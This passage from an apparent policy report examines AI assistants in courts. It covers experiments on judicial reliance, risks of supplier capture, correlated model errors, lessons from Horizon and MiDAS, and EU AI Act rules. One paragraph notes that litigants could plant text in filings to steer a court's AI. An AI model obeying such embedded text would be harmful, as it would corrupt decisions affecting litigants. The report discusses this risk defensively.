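An AI assistant that misses things may still be better than a human reviewer with no time to read the file. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles. Only 6 percent of defendants in such cases respond, so usually nobody points out the creditor's mistakes. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes to check each request for default judgment, and the average file has about 55 pages.

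The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. They found that 4 percent had defects, such as suing after the legal time limit, that should have prevented any judgment for the creditor. In 10 percent the court should have awarded less, and 32 percent contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct before getting a judgment.

They then built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, including proof of who now owns the debt. It bases its recommendation on supporting passages it finds in the file, each of which the user can check. In a controlled trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster. The gains were largest on requirements that involved a lot of searching.

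This is good evidence for using AI to check files against a fixed list. If proof of ownership is missing, the assistant can flag it because the list requires it. A contested case like the engineer's has no complete list of what the file should contain, so a gap is much harder to notice. The trial also used students, who had more time than the court's staff.

Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints with AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting cut the time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. If judges respond similarly, highlighting would be the better choice, because they could still see the rest of the page.

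Other tests count visible mistakes. A 2024 Stanford study, which Wu cites, found errors in 17 to 33 percent of answers given by legal research tools from two leading companies, though both companies say the tools have since improved. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* reports no invented sources and no incomplete responses in 100 hypothetical arbitrations, but its authors sell the system they tested. Neither test measured how often a summary of a real file leaves out a document that would have changed the result.

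A judge who uses an AI assistant can miss fewer important documents by still reading the file. Suppose 1,000 files each contain one decisive document. A hurried judge misses it in 100 of them, and the assistant misses it in 50. Relying entirely on the assistant therefore cuts the misses from 100 to 50. But if the judge and the assistant search separately, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the document in only about five files.

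### How language models decide

A tentative ruling also reflects how the model weighs a case, which can differ from how judges weigh it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, much as law students had done. Changing GPT-4o's instructions didn't make it behave more like the judges.

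Posner later described a second experiment, in which AI models and judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Posner doubts that this makes the models better judges, because he thinks judging has never been purely mechanical. For someone who wants judges to apply the rules as written, the same results are an argument for AI drafts.

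The experiments tested models' decisions, not their summaries. But a model that gives no weight to a defendant's circumstances when deciding a case might also leave them out of a summary for a judge who would have given them weight.

Models also respond to how well each side argues. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 20 model set-ups as judges, giving each the same cases argued by AI advocates of differing ability. Stronger advocates won between 58 and 71 percent of cases on average, and 90 percent in the most uneven contests, according to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*. Better lawyers presumably sway human judges too, so these figures alone don't show that AI is worse. But if the assistant drafts a ruling before the hearing, the better-argued side may start the hearing with an advantage.

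*Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing a question's format could lead models to very different readings of a legal text, a weakness chatbots also have in other uses. A judge who asks a chatbot a legal question only once would not notice this.

### When the judge sees a recommendation

Research on how judges respond to a machine's advice mostly concerns older statistical tools. One is the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use when deciding whether to release someone before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, reports that judges in one study followed the assessment's recommendations 70 percent of the time.

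Judges might have made many of those decisions anyway, so agreement doesn't prove influence. In interviews reported in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), several judges said they concentrated on the details of the case, but some of them still looked at the score before deciding and often deferred to it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) describes research that isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that the recommendations changed judges' attitude to risk.

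Experiments with other people have tested whether it helps to decide before seeing an AI's advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, recruited 150 people in Spain for the first of two experiments. Each person judged three defendants. For each defendant, they read seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. They also received a wrong assessment from what they believed was an AI system. About half saw the assessment before giving their own judgment, and the rest saw it afterwards. Across the two experiments, the wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before judging.

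Agudo and colleagues also describe a 2019 American experiment in which people estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again. People who made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and then revised it, were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first or never saw it.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed a similar experiment and concluded that deciding first can improve how people use the AI's advice, but doesn't necessarily help them recognise when the AI is more likely to be right. All these experiments used short descriptions, so they can't show what happens when a judge reads 900 pages.

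### The comparison with a law clerk

The Los Angeles court is right that this kind of influence isn't new. A clerk also chooses what to put in a memo, which the parties normally don't see. An AI assistant has some advantages over a clerk, since it can link every statement to a page, and the court can run it again with different instructions.

A judge, however, chooses her clerks, works with them every day and learns what they tend to overlook. She can ask a clerk which documents he only skimmed, whereas a model's answer to that question may be unreliable. A clerk's mistakes also affect only one judge's cases, while a supplier's tool may repeat the same mistake in many courts. Because a clerk's time is limited, judges still have to read some files themselves, but an AI assistant that works in seconds removes that limit.

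Courts also can't treat clerks and AI as alternatives, because clerks use AI too. In 2025 two federal judges had to correct filings that contained nonexistent cases and false quotations. Wu reports that the judges attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. The lawyers in the cases noticed the errors because they could read the filings, whereas they wouldn't see a private summary.

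Public pressure may not make judges check AI recommendations more carefully. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than decisions by a human. Overall, this difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, though it persisted for some groups. A court could therefore win public acceptance with a review that catches very few errors.

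### Limiting the assistant's influence

The best-tested safeguard is for the judge to form a view before seeing the AI's work. Reading the whole file first would use up most of the time the assistant saves, so a court could ask for less. In the engineer's case, the judge could read both sides' main arguments and write a few lines on her provisional view and what she still needs to know. She would open the summary only after that, and a draft ruling only after deciding. The three judges Wu interviewed already decide before seeing a draft, but that can't protect them from the influence of a chronology they read at the start.

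The assistant could also list each side's best evidence, with equal space for both. The COVID-19 experiment, in which an AI debate helped people more than a single AI adviser did, offers some indirect support for this. A single assistant that writes both lists may still omit the spreadsheet from both. The court could reduce that risk by having a separate copy of the model prepare each side's list.

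Showing the summary to the parties is the most direct way to find omissions, because the engineer's lawyer knows about the spreadsheet and has good reason to mention it. The American Arbitration Association already lets parties correct its AI's summary, but this is a working procedure rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how many omissions the parties catch. Judges may object that a summary reveals their private thinking, but a court could share the chronology and the list of evidence while keeping the judge's questions and notes private.

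The last option is for the judge to record when she departs from a draft and why. Such records would be useful because departures can make decisions better or worse. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out the relevant extra facts. Others did worse, partly because they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial. The study didn't test whether recording reasons improves decisions.

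Recording only a judge's departures from the AI's drafts could make her more compliant, since agreeing would take less work. Catalonia's system for assessing prisoners' risk of reoffending gives officials one button to confirm its assessment and another to change it. According to Agudo and colleagues, officials disagree with the system only 3.2 percent of the time, although 18 percent of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. A judge should therefore also give reasons, in her own words, for a random sample of the drafts she accepts.

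Los Angeles could test these safeguards on closed cases. Researchers would remove one important document from the assistant's summary but leave it in the file, then randomly assign judges to work with or without each safeguard. They would mainly measure how often judges found the omitted document. Half a dozen judges would be too few for a reliable answer, so the court would need to recruit judges from outside the pilot.

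## One system in many courts: capture and repeated error

If all of a country's courts use the same AI fact-finder, a single weakness, such as overlooking spreadsheets, affects every case in which a spreadsheet matters, even if nobody intends it. A shared system also attracts people who want to capture it, meaning to influence its results deliberately. Buying from a second supplier makes capture harder, but the second system may make the same mistakes as the first.

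### Who could capture a shared system

The company that supplies a court's AI has the most direct way to influence the court. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) compare the danger to Uber's practice of identifying police regulators and showing them a version of its app full of cars that never arrived. An AI company facing a lawsuit could similarly give judges a tamer product than its customers get. If it kept a record of the judges' questions, it could also learn what worried them and adjust its arguments. Ho and Martin give no example of a supplier doing this to a court, but they think contracts should prevent it.

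A supplier can also affect cases through ordinary business decisions, because a court that has tested a tool carefully may still have no control over the underlying model. beSpacific's *Shifting Sands, A Cautionary Tale* gives the example of OpenAI retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The ministry that buys and configures the system could also influence it, and in a benefits appeal the government is a party. An instruction to stop after two unanswered requests for medical records would mostly hurt claimants, who need those records to prove that they are ill, even though it might look like a sensible economy. A ministry may also want to hide faults. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to revelations that the courts service in England and Wales covered up a bug that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear.

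Frequent litigants, such as an insurer with hundreds of damp claims, can learn from the system's results without having access to it. Ho and Martin's tests suggest what they might learn. When Ho and Martin asked a model to draft questions for judges, it gave each issue about as much attention as the parties had in their written arguments. A party could therefore draw attention to its best point by writing more about it. In another test, the model accepted a false account of an earlier ruling because the question was worded as if the account were true.

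A party could include text in a filing to influence the machine rather than the judge. A court can design the system to treat everything in a filing as material to assess, never as an instruction, and can check that people are able to see all the text the machine processes. Both precautions can reduce the risk, but neither is certain to work.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

When Horizon, the accounting system in British post offices, showed money missing, the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, about 1,000 people faced prosecution and only 50 to 60 escaped conviction. About 236 went to prison. The public inquiry reported 13 suicides.

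English law made the mistake harder to expose. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who offered computer evidence had to show that the system was working properly. The Law Gazette reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought the section served "no useful purpose", and its repeal took effect in 2000. Courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes. A subpostmaster therefore had to find evidence of a fault in a system that belonged to her accuser.

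Staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, knew that it had bugs and could have exposed the error. Each subpostmaster saw only the shortfall in her own branch. Defence lawyers could challenge the figures in principle, but Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer* reports that lawyers hid evidence that would have undermined the prosecutions. Prosecution witnesses also changed their statements when the Post Office prompted them.

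Computer Weekly published seven subpostmasters' stories in 2009. Ten years later, more than 500 subpostmasters proved in a High Court lawsuit that Horizon was to blame. Courts or Parliament have since overturned more than 700 convictions. Partisan challenge exposed the error, but only after hundreds of people had combined their cases. The Post Office agreed to pay them £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. Someone acting alone had little reason to sue over a small loss, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) notes that some people were liable for only small amounts.

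The presumption is even less suitable for a language model. A till that adds up wrongly is broken, but a model may be working as designed when it invents a source. Evidence that the software was running normally would therefore do little to show a court whether the answer was right.

### Automated accusations in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. One of its methods spread a person's earnings for a three-month period evenly over the weeks, so someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits could seem to have been earning the whole time. The agency could demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount.

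When the state later reviewed these cases, it found that about 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings the system had made on its own were wrong, as were about 44 percent of the 22,589 findings in which staff had taken some part. Human involvement clearly didn't make the findings reliable. It may have reduced errors, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways.

The agency could have discovered the problem by checking a few cases against employers' weekly payroll records. At an error rate of 85 percent, about 17 of 20 randomly chosen cases would have been wrong. The people it accused knew when they had worked, but many did not see the accusation in time because the agency had sent it to an online account they no longer checked. Appeals and a federal lawsuit brought in 2015 with a trade union's support helped expose the pattern, and the agency stopped making fully automated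 findings that year. Here too, nobody examined the system as a whole until individuals had contested their own cases.

### Cybercheck and the defence lawyers

Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, makes Cybercheck, which it says uses public online data to work out where a suspect's devices were at the time of a crime. The company said that police had used Cybercheck in nearly 8,000 cases across 40 American states.

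In a murder case in Akron, Ohio, the defence found two Cybercheck reports that gave the same time and claimed accuracy, but dates more than two weeks apart. Defence lawyers also asked how the software reached its conclusions, and prosecutors in several cases withdrew the reports. In other cases, juries heard Cybercheck evidence and convicted. Police or prosecutors could have tested the software before any trial by using it to locate officers' phones on dates when they knew where the phones had been.

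Partisan challenge worked better here than in the early Horizon trials, partly because the defendants faced murder charges and had lawyers willing to investigate the software. If a defendant pleads guilty to a lesser crime, the software may never be investigated.

Cybercheck and Horizon produced evidence for one side, so the other side had an obvious reason to attack it. A court's own AI fact-finder would carry the court's authority, so judges might be less willing to hear such attacks. A court has less reason to conceal a fault than the Post Office had, but it may still be reluctant to admit one that casts doubt on thousands of its decisions.

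### Why a second system may miss the same mistakes

Courts might try to catch repeated errors by having a second AI system check the first. This works poorly if both systems tend to get the same cases wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, but accurate models from different companies also tended to share mistakes. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly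 stated connection between them.

Suppose a shared system gives the wrong answer in 1,000 of 10,000 cases. A second system checks every case, and a person reviews any case in which the two disagree. A wrong answer goes unreviewed only if the second system gives the same one.

An independent checker that errs in 10 percent of the 1,000 cases is wrong in 100 of them. If it gives the same wrong answer as the first system in a third of those, it misses about 33 mistakes. A checker with weaknesses more like the first system's might err in half of the 1,000 cases and give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those, so it would miss 300 mistakes. The one-third and 60 percent figures come from the study, but the other rates are assumptions, including those for the other 9,000 cases in the table.

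| Result in 10,000 cases | Independent checker | Similar checker |
|---|---|---|
| Checker wrong where the first system is wrong | 100 | 500 |
| Checker wrong where the first system is right | 900 | 500 |
| Mistakes missed, with three possible wrong answers | 33 | 300 |
| Mistakes missed, if the question is yes or no | 100 | 500 |
| Disagreements to review, with three possible wrong answers | 1,867 | 1,200 |

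Each checker is wrong in 1,000 cases in total, so they would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test. A court might prefer the similar checker because it creates less work for people. Overlapping errors are more dangerous on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claimant can work, because two wrong answers always match.

The study used general exam questions and models that are now at least a year old, so its figures may not apply to court files. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger overlap in wrong answers on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, they gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model,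 even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

Some of the overlap came from the questions. A few required a document the models didn't have, and one depended on a recent ruling that was probably missing from their training. A court would have the same problem after a change in the law, when every system without the new text could make the same mistake. The vote also included weak models, the worst of which was right only 57.7 percent of the time. Polling the best four might have worked better.

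Systems can also share mistakes because they read the same evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues used an auditor from a different model family in their fact-checking Tribunal, but this did not make the Tribunal's verdicts more independent of the single AI judge's verdicts. The sixty magistrates in the Outreau case had a similar problem because they all relied on one file.

### Central control in China and Brazil, local choice in the United States

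Countries differ in how far one flaw could spread. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes China as having local experiments alongside national software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments. China is also developing an AI model for its courts. In Brazil, courts build their own generative AI systems under National Council of Justice rules, which ban some uses, such as predicting from someone's personality whether they will reoffend, and require safeguards for others. Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, was in the group that worked on the rules for generative AI, so she knows them firsthand but isn't neutral about them.

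American courts mostly choose their own AI products, as Los Angeles did when it began testing Learned Hand, and this should stop a faulty product in one court from affecting all the others. But judges who choose separately may still end up with the same few products, since Ho and Martin report that federal judges were more likely to use AI from legal suppliers such as Westlaw and Lexis than general-purpose chatbots. When Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's tool to compare states' laws on open government meetings, it analysed a Pennsylvania law on municipal pensions instead. Other courts asking a similar question might get the same mistake without knowing about each other. Ho's laboratory at Stanford develops its own legal research system, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison.

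The two approaches also rely on different people to find errors. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue that common-law courts judge reliability case by case and expect the parties to challenge mistakes, while Chinese courts care more about reliability across the whole system and rely on central oversight. Transparency in China mainly lets supervisors see what courts are doing, whereas in common-law countries it helps the parties contest the result.

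Horizon shows that separate challenges are a weak safeguard, because each defendant saw only one case. A central supervisor could notice the same pattern across thousands of cases and correct the fault everywhere at once. But the supervisor might also have chosen the faulty system or want the results it produces. Courts would do better to collect errors centrally while using more than one system and giving parties the information they need to challenge each system.

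South Korea's Supreme Court is reducing its dependence on suppliers by developing its own sentencing model, at a cost of more than $7 million. That makes capture by a company less likely, but gives court administrators more control over the system that judges use.

### Making several suppliers useful

Having several suppliers protects courts against a company that raises its prices, withdraws a model or tries to influence a case, but it protects them less well against repeated error. In the Colombian test, the answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus were more like those from Google's Gemini than those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. A court choosing a second system should therefore measure which mistakes it shares with the first, instead of relying only on a difference in brand.

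Courts could also assign similar cases to two systems at random. If one recommended refusing 40 percent of disability claims and the other 55 percent, and the gap was too large to be chance, at least one of them would be making many mistakes. The comparison could reveal a slanted instruction as well as an accidental flaw, but it would miss any error that both systems made equally often.

### Tests that the courts run themselves

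Ho and Martin want the judiciary to run a secure "playground" where judges can try several models on the same question and inspect their sources. The courts would gain bargaining power by negotiating one contract for everyone. The contract would ban suppliers from keeping judges' questions or training models on them, and require suppliers to give notice of important changes. It would also limit a supplier's ability to give judges a different version of its product.

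Stanford already has an AI playground for nearly 40,000 students and staff. Running it takes one or two full-time engineers, some other support, and tens of thousands of dollars a month for the models. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) offers American court staff a simpler version, described in NCSC's *AI sandbox*, but this secure tool is based only on ChatGPT.

Judges can usefully learn by experimenting with a system, but this won't measure how often it makes a particular mistake. To measure that, courts need to test the system on closed cases whose facts are known, and repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change. They also need to check the tests for errors. Experts reviewed every question for the Colombian study, but one answer still read "thirty percent (10%)".

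### Publishing faults and reinvestigating cases

After the Horizon scandal, Richard Atkinson, then president of the Law Society, called for computer systems' standards and performance to be regularly reviewed and disclosed, as Computer Weekly reported. A published audit of a shared AI fact-finder should include the error rate for each kind of case, which side the errors hurt, and every known fault. An auditor chosen and paid by the supplier would have a reason to be lenient.

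Publishing a weakness in the system might help a frequent litigant exploit it before the court has fixed it. The court could therefore briefly delay publishing the details, but long secrecy would mostly protect a litigant who had already found the weakness in its own cases. Litigants should hear about a fault before the court decides their cases.

The best way to find unknown errors is to have people reinvestigate a random sample of cases, including ones that nobody challenged. Like a second investigator in a criminal case, they should do their own search before they see the system's findings. If the system is wrong in 10 percent of cases, a sample of 200 would contain about 20 errors, enough to show that the true rate is probably between 6 and 14 percent.

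Rare errors are harder to catch. If a flaw affects only 50 of 10,000 cases, a random sample of 200 has more than a one in three chance of missing them all. The court should therefore take extra samples from groups where mistakes are more likely or more harmful, such as people with unusual illnesses or without lawyers. This is expensive, but it doesn't rely on a second model with the same weaknesses or on a party who can afford to complain.

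### Paying for a challenge

Parties will still notice things that an official sample misses. But someone whose claim is worth £2,000 can't sensibly spend £50,000 proving that the court's software is faulty, even if the fault affects thousands of other people. The public paid one law firm £86 million to represent the Post Office at the inquiry, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. That is more than the subpostmasters won in their settlement.

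A court could pay for an independent expert and a lawyer when a party shows a plausible fault that may affect other cases. An independent panel should choose which challenges to fund, because the officials who bought the system may not want to pay for an attack on it. The party should also be able to see anonymised results from similar cases. Without them, she would be as isolated as a subpostmaster who could see only her own accounts.

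A successful challenge must also help other people the same fault may have affected. The court could find them by checking its record of the model version and instructions used in each case. It should then tell them and reopen their cases without making each of them prove the fault again.

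## Complying with European rules on AI that assists judges

The AI Act, an EU law of 2024, will soon require courts in the European Union to take some of the precautions that a shared system needs, such as keeping logs and assessing the risks before using it. The Act allows most AI systems but puts heavy obligations on those it classes as "high-risk", which include many tools for judges. It doesn't apply to courts in England or the United States.

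### How the Act classifies court systems

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers AI that helps a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, in "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and in applying the law to the facts. It also covers similar uses in arbitration and other out-of-court procedures whose outcome binds a party. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

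Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, checks finished decisions for departures from earlier patterns, or prepares for an assessment without materially influencing it. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as health, behaviour or reliability.

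Suppliers themselves decide whether their product is exempt. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, a supplier that claims the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the product in an EU database before selling it. National authorities can ask to see that documentation.

The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. It came out in May 2026, although IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that it was due on 2 February. The Commission's companion document, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

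Point 8(a) joins interpreting the facts and applying the law with "and", so the supplier of a neutral AI fact-finder could argue that it isn't covered because it only finds facts. The European Commission reads the two as alternatives, because either kind of help can matter greatly to an individual decision. This is probably the better reading, since otherwise a system that worked out who was driving a car could fall outside the rules because it left the legal consequences to the judge. But the Court of Justice could still take the wording literally.

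A supplier can't avoid the high-risk classification just by promising that a judge will review everything, because the draft guidelines treat human review as one of the duties that come with it.

### Four tools under the test

A tool that removes names from judgments before publication clearly falls outside point 8(a) and needs no exemption, because Recital 61 gives anonymisation as an example of administrative work that doesn't affect the outcome. That might change if a court used the same software to hide earlier rulings from a reviewer, since the choice of what to hide could affect the review.

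The European Commission also puts a chronology builder outside point 8(a). Its example is a tool that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence and refers the judge to the relevant passages, without evaluating the material or drawing conclusions from it. Many real chronologies don't fit that description. In the engineer's age discrimination case, for example, the choice of starting date could favour one side. Two witnesses may also give different dates for the same meeting, and software that picks one date has resolved a conflict in the evidence.

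Under the draft guidelines, resolving an ambiguity counts as interpretation, and a tool that selects the key arguments from a transcript could be high-risk. A sensible line would separate a chronology that lists every dated event, including conflicting dates, from one that chooses among them. If the chronology feeds a tool that drafts the ruling, the guidelines treat the two as a single high-risk system.

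A system that rates the credibility of witnesses is almost certainly high-risk under the AI Act, because it interprets evidence for the judge. It can't be exempt, because evaluating a person's reliability is profiling. In a criminal court it may also fall under the Act's separate list for law enforcement, which includes polygraphs and tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence. A court could still use a high-risk system if the supplier and the court met the Act's requirements, unless another law prohibited it.

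It is less clear whether software that lists contradictions between a witness's statements, without scoring the witness, would be exempt. If a judge used it only after drafting the judgment, to check that the draft dealt with every factual question, the European Commission would probably exempt it as an improvement to finished human work. If the judge used it before drafting, it would probably count as help with interpreting the facts. Courts would therefore have a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to let judges form their own view before using the software.

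The court-appointed AI expert is the most disputed of the four. In the damp dispute, a surveyor appointed by the court uses AI to analyse moisture readings. Under the draft, such experts "may in some cases" act on the court's behalf, depending on whether the court set the task and controls how the expert carries it out. An expert hired by one side doesn't qualify, but the surveyor seems to.

But a system's classification depends on the purpose its supplier gives it. If the supplier sells the moisture software to the building trade and never mentions courts, the software may not be high-risk even when a court's expert uses it. The same problem arises when a judge consults a general chatbot, as the Dutch judge did about solar panels. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the supplier's duties. A court or a surveyor could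 become responsible for a chatbot's training data, which neither can inspect. A court can reduce this risk by using only products whose suppliers accept judicial use in writing.

An AI investigator would probably be high-risk too, because reading records and deciding which clinic to contact next involves interpreting facts. Point 8(a) doesn't cover mere retrieval of information, so a program that only fetches the records a judge names could fall outside it.

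### What the duties require

The main duties for high-risk systems are in Articles 8 to 27, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains, and the right to an explanation is in Article 86. The table applies six of these provisions to the damp dispute, assuming that the surveyor's system is high-risk.

| Duty | What the Act requires | In the damp dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | The supplier uses relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible | The data include old houses as well as new extensions |
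| Logging | The system records its operation automatically, and its user keeps the logs for at least six months | The log shows which readings the system processed |
| Accuracy | The supplier makes the system suitably accurate and states how accurate it is | The instructions give an error rate for finding the cause of damp |
| Human oversight | A competent person can understand, override or stop the system | The surveyor can reject the diagnosis |
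| Rights assessment | Before first use, a public body identifies who could suffer harm and plans for complaints | The court considers homeowners without lawyers |
| Explanation | A person whom the decision harms can ask what part the system played | The homeowner learns how the system affected the finding |

The accuracy duty sets no minimum score and doesn't require separate results for each side, so a supplier could report a good overall score without showing how much of the defence's evidence the system misses. Many lawsuits last longer than the minimum period for keeping logs, so a court should keep the logs until the last appeal is over.

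The EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight may be weaker than it sounds. The Act explicitly requires separate human verification only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* (Strikaitė-Latušinskaja, 2025) therefore overstates the rule when it says the Act forbids any decision based only on AI output without such verification. For court systems, the Act requires suppliers to make overseers aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. It doesn't require judges to reach a provisional view before seeing the output, although experiments support that precaution.

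### When the duties begin

The duties for court systems apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), but the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it. The main reasons the European Union gave were that the technical standards were late and that many countries hadn't set up the bodies needed to assess and supervise AI systems.

A supplier that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns against expecting another delay, because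 the new date doesn't depend on the standards being ready.

Systems in use before December 2027 fall under the Act only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards. A court could therefore buy a system in November 2027 and avoid the duties for some time. Even without such a change, systems intended for public authorities must comply by a final deadline, which the original Act set at 2 August 2030. It isn't clear whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change, though it can affect the answers as much as a redesign.

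The Omnibus didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains the right to an explanation. But that right covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. A litigant who asked for an explanation before then would probably fail.

### The Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and includes countries outside it, such as the United Kingdom and Turkey. Its European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) adopted an ethical charter on AI in courts in 2018. The charter's five principles are respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency and fairness, and user control. In the charter, CEPEJ encourages using AI to search case law but has extreme reservations about using it to profile individuals in criminal cases. The charter isn't binding, so a litigant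 can't sue a court for ignoring it.

The Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises the same organisation, took a similar position in its Opinion No. 26 of 2023. It accepted technology that assists judges but opposed technology that replaces them, and it wanted judges to have a say in designing and introducing the tools that assist them. Such a say would help courts that fear control by a ministry or a supplier, but this opinion too is only advisory.

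The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI binds only the states that ratify it. According to Strikaitė-Latušinskaja, these states must document AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and must enable people to contest decisions that AI substantially informed. They must also make sure that AI doesn't undermine judicial independence or access to justice. The convention has no specific rules for judging, so each country has to work out how these duties apply to a summary or an expert report.

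### National rules

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves more decisions to judges than recital 61 does. Under Article 15, the judge makes every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. An Italian court therefore couldn't simply accept a machine's finding that a witness lied and leave only the verdict to the judge. The law allows AI to be used for organising court services, simplifying judges' work and administrative tasks. It sets no standard for how closely a judge must examine an AI summary before adopting its account of the facts.

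The same article makes the Ministry of Justice responsible for regulating these permitted uses. Until the AI Act is fully in effect, any test or use of AI in the ordinary courts also needs the ministry's authorisation. This may keep unsuitable products out, but it gives the government considerable influence over the tools judges use.

Spain's Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 lets court software generate all or part of a draft that supports a judicial decision. The draft has no legal force until the responsible official validates it. The software may produce a draft only when the user wants one, and the user must be free to change all of it. A judge can therefore wait to request a draft until she has made up her mind, but the law doesn't require her to.

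Under an older restriction in French data protection law, a court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may not rest on automated processing of personal data designed to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. This could well prevent a French court from relying on a credibility rater that the AI Act would allow. Since 2019 France has also banned people from reusing judges' names to analyse or predict how they decide cases. The ban makes it harder for an insurer to build profiles of judges, but it could also hinder research into how individual judges respond to AI drafts.

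### The parties' right to comment

Under the AI Act, a court must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. The right to an explanation applies only after the decision. Neither rule entitles the homeowner to read the AI expert's draft, inspect its search log or ask for a rerun while the result can still change.

She would have to rely instead on the right to a fair trial, which the parents in *Mantovanelli* used successfully against a human expert's report, and on national procedure such as the French contradictoire principle. These protections don't depend on whether a system is high-risk. This matters for chronology builders because, if the Commission is right that they fall outside point 8(a), the Act gives the parties neither notice nor an explanation.

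The European Commission explains that, under 2025 amendments to the EU directive on consumer disputes, parties to out-of-court procedures will have to be told if a body uses automated means in its decision-making, and will be able to ask for a human to review the outcome. Consumers who use these procedures could therefore have a more explicit right to human review than people in court.

### Partisan AI and shared suppliers

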